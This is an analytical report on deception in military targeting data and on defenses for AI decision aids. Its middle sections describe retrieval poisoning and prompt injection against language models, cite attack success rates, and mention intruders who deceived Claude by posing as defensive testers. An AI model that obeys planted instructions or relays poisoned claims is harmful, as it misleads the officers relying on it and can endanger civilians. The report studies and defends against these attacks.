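A check that caught most honest mistakes last year will probably catch most of them this year, because nobody steers them toward its gaps, but a liar can look for those gaps and use them. Suppose a program compares target records with satellite pictures and has found 950 of the last 1,000 errors. The 50 it missed might all concern buildings whose use changed while the outside stayed the same. An adversary who works this out will lie only about what happens indoors, and the program will catch almost none of these lies.

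A deceiver also needs a channel to the analysts and may lose it if they discover the deception. Defenders can therefore protect the channel as well as examine the story, though protecting the channel would not help with an old record that nobody falsified.

### Informants, decoys and false ship tracks

On August 22, 2008, American and Afghan forces attacked Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan. A week later, Afghan officials said the raid had relied on misleading information from a rival clan (Asia-Plus, 2008). The head of the Afghan parliament's defense committee told RFE/RL that the government had dismissed two senior officers for passing on false reports of Pakistani, Chechen and Taliban fighters. The clan may have made up the story and the officers may have passed it on, but neither account shows whether the officers knew it was false.

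UN officials said up to 90 civilians died, most of them children. One US-led inquiry acknowledged six civilian deaths. A later investigation by US Central Command counted 33 civilian deaths and 22 insurgent deaths, and concluded that the American and Afghan forces had acted on credible intelligence, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The intelligence could still have been planted, because an informant who wants a rival's village attacked will make the lie credible by describing what the attackers already expect to find. The tip may also have been partly true, if insurgents were there.

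Decoys can deceive analysts even when no one lies to them. In 2022, Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American mobile rocket launcher. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, which relays a Washington Post report, says the copies could look exactly like real launchers through a Russian drone's camera. Within a few weeks, they had drawn at least ten cruise missiles. The drone crews could honestly report seeing launchers, because a decoy has to fool only the sensor the enemy is using.

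Russia seems to have counted some of the decoys as destroyed launchers. A US diplomat quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) said Russia had claimed to hit more of the launchers than the United States had sent. Some of the excess may have been propaganda, but a Russian analyst with a good estimate of the deliveries could have noticed the discrepancy without being able to tell a wooden decoy from a real launcher.

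Ships' reported positions can be false too. Large vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes an investigation that began with nine tracks the Swedish navy had confirmed were false. The analysts found a technical pattern common to all nine, searched worldwide data for it, and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European. They could compare 15 of these with satellite pictures taken at the right moment, and none showed a ship at the broadcast position. When the same ships sent normal signals, the pictures showed them at the positions they broadcast.

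In June 2021, false tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender at a Russian-held naval base in Crimea while a live webcam showed it docked in Odesa. A few days later the ship did sail past Crimea, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots. Global Fishing Watch could not say how the false positions had entered the data, but warned that someone could use such a track to justify an attack.

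The satellite test in that investigation will stay useful longer than the test for a technical pattern. A forger who reads about the pattern can remove it, but putting a warship into somebody else's satellite picture is much harder. Publishing the pattern has not ended the faking of ship positions. Scientific American reports that an oil analyst found a tanker, since seized, broadcasting a false position.

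### Planted documents and prompt injection

An adversary may be able to influence a language model's answers by planting a document in the store the model retrieves from. The document has to resemble the question closely enough for the search program to select it, and it has to contain the false answer. The adversary needs no access to the model or to the user's question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the document stays in the store, so it can affect every later search on the same subject.

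The controlled part of the American target database would be hard to reach this way, since only the responsible producer can change a record. But a decision aid may also draw on news reports, captured papers, intercepted messages and reports from allies, all of which contain text written by outsiders and sometimes by the enemy. For example, an enemy officer who knows somebody is listening can say something false on the radio, and a linguist will translate and file it in good faith.

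A planted document can do harm through a plain false claim, such as that soldiers have moved into a clinic, or through a prompt injection, which is text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. An injection might be an order to leave another report out of the summary, for example. A person who read both documents would probably spot the injection, because reports about buildings do not normally contain orders to software, but the false claim would look like any other report.

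People can also lie to a model directly. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that intruders had told its model Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests.

### How often the attacks succeed

Greshake and colleagues drew attention to this kind of prompt injection in 2023, and Zou and colleagues then developed PoisonedRAG, which plants false claims. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both attacks on two small models of the time, with one planted passage among ten. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on three somewhat newer small models.

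Two other studies tested agents, which are models that can use tools as well as answer questions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, ran more than 21,000 attacks on undefended models.

| Tested by | Attack | Success rate without added defenses |
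|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, 2024 | False claim | 37–86% |
| Xiang and colleagues, 2024 | Prompt injection | 66–100% |
| Quan and colleagues, 2026 | False claim (PoisonedRAG) | 32–61% |
| Quan and colleagues, 2026 | Prompt injection | 24–53% |
| Public competition, 2026 | Prompt injection | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model |
| *INFUSE*, 2026 | Prompt injection | 19.6% on average |

The fall in prompt injection is probably real, but the table exaggerates it. In the first four rows, the attacker only had to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. In the competition, the attacker had the harder task of making the model carry out a harmful action with an attack that met conditions for concealment. But the competitors could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually could not.

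A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection if attempts are easy to repeat. Against the most robust model in the competition, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success, would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures, and defenders may notice 200 strange documents.

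More capable models are not always safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6 percent, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 percent. The competition's organizers likewise found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

There is less reason to expect progress against plain false claims than against planted instructions. A developer can train a model never to follow instructions in retrieved documents, but retrieval is useless if the model never relies on what the documents say. However, the figures for false claims come only from small models, and none of these studies included the same test on a leading 2026 model.

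### Answering from each document separately

In ordinary retrieval, the model reads all the documents together, so one planted document can affect how it interprets the other nine. Xiang and colleagues designed a defense called RobustRAG that prevents this. They call the approach "isolate-then-aggregate," and its simplest version works as follows:

1. The search program fetches the ten documents that best match the question.
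2. The model answers the question ten times, each time from one document only. If the document is no help, it answers "I don't know."
3. A program counts the answers.
4. The system gives the answer with the most votes.

A planted document now controls one vote, whatever it contains, because even a successful prompt injection affects only the run in which the model reads the document.

Suppose eight documents indicate that a building is a clinic and two indicate that it is a barracks. An attacker then alters some of the eight. Each alteration moves one vote from "clinic" to "barracks," so it narrows the gap by two.

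| Documents altered | Votes for clinic | Votes for barracks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | Clinic |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Clinic |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Clinic |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Barracks |

In general, the winner is safe against *d* altered documents if it leads by more than 2*d* votes. Here the lead is six, so two alterations cannot change the result, but three might. If the attacker adds documents instead, each new one pushes the lowest-ranked document out of the ten, which at worst has the same effect as altering one.

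This is a mathematical guarantee, which is unusual in computer security. Xiang and colleagues note that researchers have often declared a defense robust after testing it against known attacks, and then someone has broken it with an attack designed for it. The voting rule holds even against an attacker who fully understands the system.

Voting is harder when answers are free text, because a program may not recognize "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the documents. With ten usable answers and the researchers' default settings, a keyword has to appear in at least two of them, so RobustRAG drops a word that appears in only one planted document. A second version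 combines the model's word-by-word probabilities instead.

When one of the ten passages was planted, the researchers could guarantee correct answers to 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of questions with short free-text answers. The system often answered the other questions correctly, but without a guarantee. In actual attacks, it gave the planted answer at most 15 percent of the time. When five of the ten passages were planted, the researchers could not guarantee any correct answers, because the genuine passages could no longer outnumber the planted ones.

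Isolation also stops a model from combining documents. Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions typically require facts from two documents. Even with no attack, RobustRAG cut accuracy from 71–76 percent to 55–57 percent. Attacks on HotpotQA succeeded in 19–40 percent of cases, far more often than on the other two question sets.

This is a serious weakness for targeting, where a conflict between two documents is often the useful clue. A model that processes a database entry in one run and an analyst's note about a school in another cannot detect the conflict between them. The vote count does retain some evidence of it, so a decision aid should show the officer the vote split and the dissenting documents along with the winning answer.

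Later defenses try to keep the benefit of a majority without fully isolating the documents. *RAGSentinel* runs the question with each document through a separate, smaller model and measures how the document changes that model's internal state. It removes the documents whose effect differs most from the rest and passes at most half of the original set to the main model. With one planted document in ten, attacks succeeded 3 to 11 percent of the time. The guarantee again requires most of the documents to be genuine. It also assumes that planted documents produce clearly different internal states, which nobody can confirm in advance for a new subject. The filter reduced accuracy only slightly for two of the three models, but by up to 15 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

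*PRA-RAG* (2026) instead samples small groups of documents and combines the model's internal representations of them. Its standard test uses eight documents, one of them planted, so it also assumes that most documents are genuine.

A defense can cause errors of its own. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without planted documents, and with and without defenses. Some defenses led the model to give the attacker's answer when it otherwise would not have. A filter could have this effect by removing honest documents. The usual success rate obscures these errors because it combines them with the attacks the defense stopped.

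### When the votes come from one source

The guarantee assumes that an attacker alters at most two documents, but falsifying one source can change many more. Suppose that the eight documents calling the building a clinic are a patrol's report and seven briefings that repeat it. An attacker who falsifies the report before the briefings are written changes all eight votes, and the result becomes 10 to 0 for "barracks." The arithmetic is still correct, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the attacker has in effect altered eight documents.

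Most of the documents can also be wrong before any attack. If eight briefings repeat an outdated barracks entry and two recent reports describe a clinic, the system will answer "barracks", and that answer will be provably robust against two alterations. A filter that removes unusual documents might discard the two correct reports.

The remedy is to count one vote per source. The eight briefings then count as one vote, and the two reports, if independent, outvote them 2 to 1. But the system must recognize copies, and language models are bad at discounting them. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, supported by invented news reports.

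| Model | Lies accepted after one report | After three identical copies | After three copies and a note that all came from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and a note saying the reports shared a source did not significantly change their judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It had accepted 64 percent of the lies after one report, so it should have accepted about as many after three copies of one report. Instead it rejected every claim, true or false. It seems to have treated the note as a warning. All four models are now fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

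Software can remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues' program for detecting similar text caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second program compared names, dates and figures, on the assumption that an independent reporter usually finds some new details. It caught 81 to 91 percent of the reworded articles and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

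When the researchers used both programs on real articles with inserted claims, the share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from at least 57 percent to 9 percent for copies and 14 percent for rewrites. When the rewriter had added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34 percent of the lies.

The second program did much worse on ordinary journalism. It recognized only 17 percent of pairs in which two outlets had written separate articles from the same source, because reporters add their own details. Intelligence officers who write up a colleague's report probably do the same. The researchers also had no defense against collusion, in which two outlets agree on a lie and write it up separately. A rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources let through every such lie and rejected half of the true claims.

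Better text analysis cannot fully solve the problem, as Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. Two identical reports justify more confidence if they are independent than if one copies the other. The text is the same in both cases, so no program that sees only the text can always give the right probability. In Bara's experiments, a program that grouped similar reports was affected far more by their wording than by whether they came from the same evidence.

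Decision aids can also add to the problem without anyone intending to deceive. If one model summarizes a report, another translates it, and staff save both results, the store contains three documents based on one observation, and a later vote would count all three.

### Signed provenance

To count sources correctly, a system needs to know each document's provenance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a statement, even when nothing shows that the claim is genuine. Someone planting a false statement could therefore influence how much weight a model gives it by writing "source: satellite imagery" above it.

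A digital signature makes that kind of impersonation difficult. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the document, and the receiver's software checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. Each office that handles a report could sign its own version together with a link to the version it received. A program could then trace eight briefings, for example, back to one patrol report and count them as a single source.

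Such links would also help with corrections like the fabricator notice that nobody attached to an informant's report on Iraq. If every later document that used the report had linked to the original, a program could have flagged them all on the day of the notice. This works only if each office records the link, even when an officer retells a report from memory.

A valid signature shows that a certain key signed a certain text, not that the text is true. A photograph of a wooden decoy rocket launcher can carry a valid signature. Signatures also remain valid when the facts change, so a 2013 entry listing a building as a barracks would still pass the check after a school had moved in.

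Bara adds that a provenance record can show that reports share an origin but cannot prove that they don't. If two informants heard the same rumor, the files would still show two separate sources. People who want to seem independent may also leave out or falsify the origin of what they report. A signature would help investigators later identify who had done so.

### Keeping data apart from instructions

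Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text. Developers can mark the documents as data and train the model not to follow instructions in them. This helps, but the model still has to recognize those instructions, and every model in the 2026 competition sometimes failed.

A stricter design uses two models. The first can use tools and receives the officer's request but never the documents. The second reads the documents but has no tools, and it can reply only by filling in a form, for example by choosing a building's function from a fixed list. Even if a planted instruction takes over the second model, the attacker can change only what that model enters in the form.

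That may be enough to cause a mistaken strike. The form has to allow the answer "barracks" because some buildings are barracks. The design protects against instructions in the text, but a false report can lead the second model to choose "barracks" without containing any instruction.

The form can also remove useful evidence. If a report says that a building is a barracks "according to a man who wants the owner's land," a field for the building's function has no room for the attribution. A free-text field would preserve it, but would also let planted instructions through to whatever reads the field next.

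### Limits on what a model may do

Another defense limits the damage from injections that succeed. Once a model has read text from an untrusted source, the surrounding software blocks certain actions, such as sending messages, changing records or running programs. Because the software enforces the block, the model cannot override it.

The most useful limit on a decision aid would probably be to bar it from writing to the target database and the no-strike list. A model misled by a planted document could still give one officer a bad answer, but it could not turn that answer into an official record that others rely on. The same rule could stop the model from saving its summaries as if they were new reports.

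However, the main product of a decision aid is a recommendation, and no limit on the model's tools can block that without making the aid useless. If a false report leads the model to identify a clinic as a barracks, its answer alone can cause harm, because an officer can then take the action that the software is not allowed to take.

Deciding what counts as untrusted is also hard. Almost everything a military knows about an enemy comes from people it does not control, so a rule covering all of it would always be in force. Staff would ask for exceptions, most likely for allied services and their own collectors, whose reports they use most.

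### A false report from a trusted channel

The defenses are weakest against those exceptions. Curveball's invented story about Iraq's mobile weapons factories came through a foreign intelligence service and an American agency. Both issued the reports themselves, so every signature would have been valid. His story contained no orders to software, and a model that read it would have had no reason to take a forbidden action.

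Giving each document a vote would have made matters worse, because the American agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. If each source had one vote instead, those reports would have counted only once, which would have been valuable because the analysts believed they had much more evidence than that. But his would still have been nearly the only vote on the question. The evidence against him came from things he could not influence, such as a wall in a satellite picture and records of his travel.

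Azizabad raises the same difficulty on a shorter timescale. If the Afghan lawmaker was right, two of the government's own senior officers passed it false reports. Signatures would have made it easy to identify those officers after the attack, but beforehand would have given the planners one more reason to believe the reports.

Stronger signatures may also lead adversaries to recruit or deceive someone who already has a key, once outsiders can no longer slip documents into the store. Deception is usually safer for the adversary than recruitment, because an officer who believes a false report will sign it willingly and defend it sincerely when a colleague asks about it.

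## Automatic checks on a target record

Before anyone plans a strike from a target record, software can run several checks that compare its reports with evidence that did not come from the people who wrote them. These checks are useful because a report with a valid signature can still be false. Each check can detect only some kinds of false description.

| Check | Out of date | Wrong identity | Misread behavior | Wrong location | Fabricated |
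|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the evidence | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Change in imagery since the label was set | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Conflict with other databases | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Public maps and websites | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Identity matching | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expected evidence that is missing | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

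False descriptions based on misread behavior are the hardest to catch with automatic checks, because there may be no finished record to check before the strike, as in Uruzgan. In Kabul, a public map might still have helped if it had listed the supposed militant hideout as an aid group's office.

### How fast records go wrong

The simplest check calculates how long ago somebody last observed a site. To interpret the result, staff need to know how fast descriptions go out of date. Suppose 3 percent of sites change use each year (an invented rate) and none change back. After one year, 97 percent of the records are still right. After two years, 97 percent of that 97 percent, or about 94 percent, are still right, and so on.

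| Years since last observation | Records still right | Records now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3% |
| 5 | 86% | 14% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 54% | 46% |

About a quarter of the ten-year-old records are wrong, even if every analyst who wrote one was careful.

A check that rejects every record over a fixed age can reject records that are more reliable than ones it accepts, because some sites change use much faster than others. If 6 percent of ordinary town buildings change use each year and 0.5 percent of underground bunkers do, a two-year-old record of a town building has about a 12 percent chance of being wrong, and a ten-year-old record of a bunker has about a 5 percent chance. A five-year limit would accept the first record and reject the second.

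It would be better to limit a record's chance of error than its age. To keep that chance below 5 percent at these rates, an agency would have to recheck the town building every ten months, but the bunker only every ten years. It could estimate the real rates by rechecking a random sample of old records in each category.

A fixed age limit also produces many warnings at once, which makes them easy to bypass, as commanders reportedly did before the war with Iran. And it can miss a record that was false from the start, such as the Belgrade target file, which was only weeks old.

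### Comparing new pictures with the right old ones

A comparison of pictures can show whether anything at the site has actually changed. A program would do this in four steps:

1. Find the picture on which the analyst based the label, or the one closest to it in date.
2. Line it up with the latest picture, so that each building covers the same part of both.
3. Mark the differences, and discard those that come from shadows, seasons or parked cars.
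4. Test whether the remaining differences fit the label.

Such a program could have detected many signs that the Minab school was not a working base. Besides the new wall and the murals, Just Security lists the removal of watchtowers, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The field alone would prove little, since bases can have sports fields too. The missing watchtowers and the public entrances are stronger evidence, because a working base has good reason to keep its watchtowers and little reason to open three entrances to the street.

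A program that compares pictures of a site can miss a change if the older picture was taken after the change. At Minab, the wall and the separate entrance were in place by 2016, so a program that compared a picture from 2025 with one from 2026 would have found almost no change and might have reported that the site was stable.

In the usual practice that Albergotti describes, human reviewers request a comparison after they notice an anomaly, so the software checks only sites that somebody already doubts. If it ran on every record, it could find changes that people overlook.

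Comparing views of a building's exterior over time won't reveal a change that happened entirely indoors. It also won't expose a wrong location, because a bakery mistakenly recorded as a rocket store may have looked the same for thirty years. To catch that error, the software has to check whether the building looks like a rocket store.

### Other databases and public maps

A program can also look up the target's coordinates in a second database. If one database lists a barracks there and the other lists a clinic, somebody needs to find out why. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the second database may have copied the first, as happened with the Belgrade coordinates.

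Soon after the Minab strike, Defense One (2026) inferred from early reports that Central Command was selecting targets too fast to check the Defense Intelligence Agency's data against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's. The comparison would have helped only if the geospatial agency had described the school from its own images instead of adopting the old label.

Palantir was demonstrating a check of this general kind in 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians may be. The search always includes the no-strike list. The customer chooses any other data sets, the radius, and how many times to run the check during the targeting process.

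The meaning of a clean result therefore depends on which records the customer searches. A command that searches only the no-strike list will miss any school the list omits, even one at the missile's aim point. It is not publicly known whether Central Command ran this check on the Minab target.

The magazine acknowledges that the no-strike list can be out of date. Palantir therefore sees potential in adding phone locations, as well as recent photos and videos from social media or aid groups. Much of this material is too large and disorganized for staff to search by hand in the time they have, so the company offers AI tools that scan it for signs of civilians. A user then confirms or rejects each finding. Phone data would be especially useful because they are independent of the target database. If enough parents carried phones, the data would show a cluster of phones at a school gate twice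 a day, even if the official entry described the building as something else.

According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person for review. This would be cheap and could catch wrong locations as well as outdated labels. An agency could copy the maps in advance so that its searches would not reveal which sites interested it.

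Public maps have gaps, though, probably the worst in poor or closed countries. Anyone may be able to edit the maps, so an army could list its own barracks as a school. A sensible rule would delay a strike on any site mapped as a school until somebody has checked it, but would give very little weight to the absence of a school on the map.

### Matching people

Identity errors need a different method, because every fact in the file may be true of someone. A matching program compares details such as names, birth years, home villages and telephone numbers, and estimates the likelihood that two entries describe the same person.

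The strength of a match depends on how many other people would match by chance. In an invented province of 200,000 men, where one in 500 has the same name as a wanted commander, 400 men have that name. If one in 40 of them was born in the same year as the commander, ten match on name and birth year, so a man who matches on both is still probably the wrong man. If only one man in 100 comes from the commander's village, the expected number of accidental matches on all three facts falls to 0.1, and a match on all three is fairly good evidence.

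A match on several facts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the facts are not independent. Cousins, for example, often share a family name and a village. A program that multiplies the rates at which each fact occurs, as if the facts were unrelated, will overstate the probability that a person is the target when that person is a relative or someone else likely to be confused with the target.

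A good matching program would also look for signs that one file describes two people. In the Takhar case, software could have checked whether the names Muhammad Amin and Zabet Amanullah appeared in different places on the same day, or compared the life histories attached to them.

### Evidence that should exist

The most demanding check tests whether a site shows the visible signs that its label implies. A barracks housing sixty soldiers, for example, needs food deliveries and usually has a guard. A program could hold a list of such signs for each category of site and report any that are missing.

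Suppose guards are visible in a week of pictures at 90 percent of occupied barracks but at only 20 percent of buildings wrongly recorded as barracks, and that 2 percent of the records are wrong. If a week of good pictures shows no guard, the chance that the record is wrong rises to 14 percent. That justifies a closer look at the record, but not deleting it.

Failing to see a feature is evidence that it is absent only if the search would have revealed it. If clouds covered the site all week, seeing no guards is not evidence that there were none. The Belgrade reviewers saw no flag or seal on the embassy in their satellite pictures, but this was poor evidence that the building was not an embassy unless a flag would have been visible from above.

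This check is also the most promising one against lies. When an informant reports a weapons cache, the program could look for other traces that a real one should have left, such as a truck making the delivery. It could also check whether the informant was where he claimed to be, which is how travel records eventually exposed Curveball.

### What it costs to check 1,000 records

Every check also flags some correct records. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are false, and a check catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

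| | False records | True records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

About one flag in four is correct. An analyst can tolerate that rate, and it is much better than the 6 percent in the earlier example, where a language model challenged target records without outside evidence.

If each flag takes two hours to settle, all 65 would take 130 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to examine every record by hand. At eight hours a day, Central Command's one remaining full-time specialist in civilian protection would need more than three working weeks to settle them.

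The Pentagon planned for this kind of work in its 2022 strategy on civilian harm, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. They could not be certain, and some had presumably worked on the program, but a flag is clearly less useful if nobody has time to follow it up.

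Adding checks increases the burden of reviewing false alarms. If a command ran six checks, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and the false alarms were unrelated, at least one check would wrongly flag about 26 percent of the accurate records. The command could require two flags before anyone acted, but then it would miss errors that only one check can detect, such as a mistaken identity. It would do better to rank the flags by strength, so that reviewers see a school on the site first and an old date by itself near the end.

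### What a clean result is worth

Of the 935 records that the check does not flag, four are false. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a record is false from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent, so a reviewer is right to be more confident in it.

The danger of automatic checks is that reviewers may stop looking for errors themselves. The next table gives the number of false records, out of 20, that would get through if reviewers without software caught half of them and anyone who followed up a flag always found the truth.

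| | Reviewers still examine clean records | Reviewers wave clean records through |
|---|---|---|
| No software check | 10 | does not apply |
| Check that catches 80% | 2 | 4 |
| Check that cannot detect this kind of error | 9 or 10 | 19 |

With a working check, even careless reviewers let through fewer false records than careful reviewers would without one. This is a strong argument for the software, and critics who worry only about complacency tend to miss it. But the check in the bottom row is worse than none, because it cannot detect errors and flags false records only as often as true ones. It catches one of the 20 false records by luck, and the reviewers trust the other 19 because they were not flagged.

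An overall catch rate can hide which kinds of error a check misses. If the 16 records that the check caught all described outdated buildings, and the four it missed were all cases of mistaken identity, a clean result would be strong evidence that a building had not changed but would not help establish that a man had been correctly identified. Test results should therefore give a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

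A reviewer may rely on a check that never ran. Central Command staff may have done this if they expected Maven to flag the outdated Minab record. A display can reduce this risk by showing "checked, no conflict found," "not checked," and "no data available" as separate results.

### What changed after Minab

Central Command has tightened how it reviews and refreshes planned targets since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a news article of September 22, 2026. The command also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military has added more public-source material to show civilian activity around targets.

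*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) quotes a Palantir statement, reported by Bloomberg, that the new function can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target." The function is also supposed to find mistakes that human reviewers missed. In the same reporting, the company said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." That may be fair as a statement about who was at fault in February, but the new function does identify such deficiencies, so customers will now reasonably expect it to find them.

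These four accounts are less independent than they look, because they all seem to draw on Bloomberg's investigation. Erfan's newsletter relays it, and the Yeshiva World article cites Bloomberg for parts of its account. IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) attributes the same findings to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, but it seems to rest on Bloomberg's reporting, as does the EconoTimes article about Maven's recommendation. Bloomberg relied on unnamed officials and a company statement.

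The claim also became firmer as it was repeated. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, but the article lists overreliance on AI as only one of three failures. The Pentagon's most direct acknowledgment so far seems to be testimony by Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a false entry that Maven flags stays there until the responsible producer changes it. In the meantime, another command could use the same entry. Every confirmed flag should therefore automatically start a change request with a deadline for an answer.

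None of these accounts reports how often the new function catches errors or raises false alarms. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave harm to civilians.

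A good test of this function in Maven would use several hundred old records, chosen without the engineers' knowledge, whose sites somebody has since checked on the ground or from fresh pictures. The Pentagon could publish the resulting rates without naming any site. It would not be enough for Palantir to show that Maven now catches the Minab record, because engineers who knew about that case would naturally have built the function to catch it.

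### Palantir's case for civilian protection

Palantir has begun to present its software publicly as a way to protect civilians. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, November 18, 2026) links this emphasis to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Nine days earlier, Garrett (2026) reported for NPR in *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny* that the company had hired Jon Tester, a former senator from Montana.

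Palantir has a commercial motive. Harper reports that the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion last year, and that in March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a permanent program. But the company was demonstrating its civilian-harm check months before the Minab strike, so it did not invent the idea in response to the scandal.

Research by people with no stake in the company also supports the argument. Larry Lewis of CNA found the same kinds of misidentification recurring across wars, and engineers can write checks for mistakes that recur. CNA's study of AI and civilian harm also looked for recurring causes that software could address. Both give good reasons to expect a well-designed check to help, although neither measures how well any existing product works.

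Faster checking could also ease commanders' frustration with slow target approval. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led early air operations in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in 2015 sometimes needed more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved because the rules demanded certainty about civilians. Software that gathered the evidence in an hour might give the same assurance, and commanders would have less reason to skip the check.

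Deptula supports such tools for small campaigns but thinks they would not apply in a war with China, where forces might attack thousands of targets a day and the most valuable ones would be in buried command centers far from civilians. The Iran war is evidence against this view, because it was a fast campaign against a state's fixed military sites, and one of those sites shared a wall with a school. An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that using speed to one's advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians."

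### More checking or more targets

A command can use the hours that software saves to examine each target more carefully or to prepare more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says militaries use these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

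Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). She adds that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

Preparing more targets could cancel the benefit of the check. In the invented example, a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 false records without the check and four with it. If the command then prepares 5,000 targets, the check misses 20 false records, so as many reach the strike list as before. The check also raises 325 flags instead of 65.

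If the check works as well as in the example, each strike would still be five times less likely to rest on a false record. Hitting more targets sooner might also shorten a war, but this is doubtful in the case of Iran, where fighting continued nearly nine months after the first strikes. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

How officials describe success gives some support to Feldstein's worry. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, cited the number of targets struck in Iran as an example of "using AI at scale," Harper reports. A command can raise that number by approving doubtful targets instead of stopping to check them. If the Pentagon also counted the records that staff corrected or withdrew before a strike, commanders would get some credit for checking.

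Software can also fail on many records at once. Human reviewers overlook different things on different days, so a second reviewer catches some of what the first one missed. A program that cannot recognize a school in a converted barracks will probably miss every such school in the country, and running it again will not find them.

A false record that passes the check becomes known only if survivors, journalists or investigators establish who died. The software's successes are hidden too, because a strike that staff cancel after the software flags a record makes no news. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, but public records could hardly have contained such evidence even if it had. The military could settle much of this by rechecking, from its own files, a random sample of the targets that Maven passed as well as those it flagged.

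## Human review and the duty to verify

Under the law of war, the people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, whatever software they use. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires them to do "everything feasible" to verify that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. They must also take constant care to spare civilians.

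The United States has not ratified the protocol. But it accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law, which binds states outside the treaty, as Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

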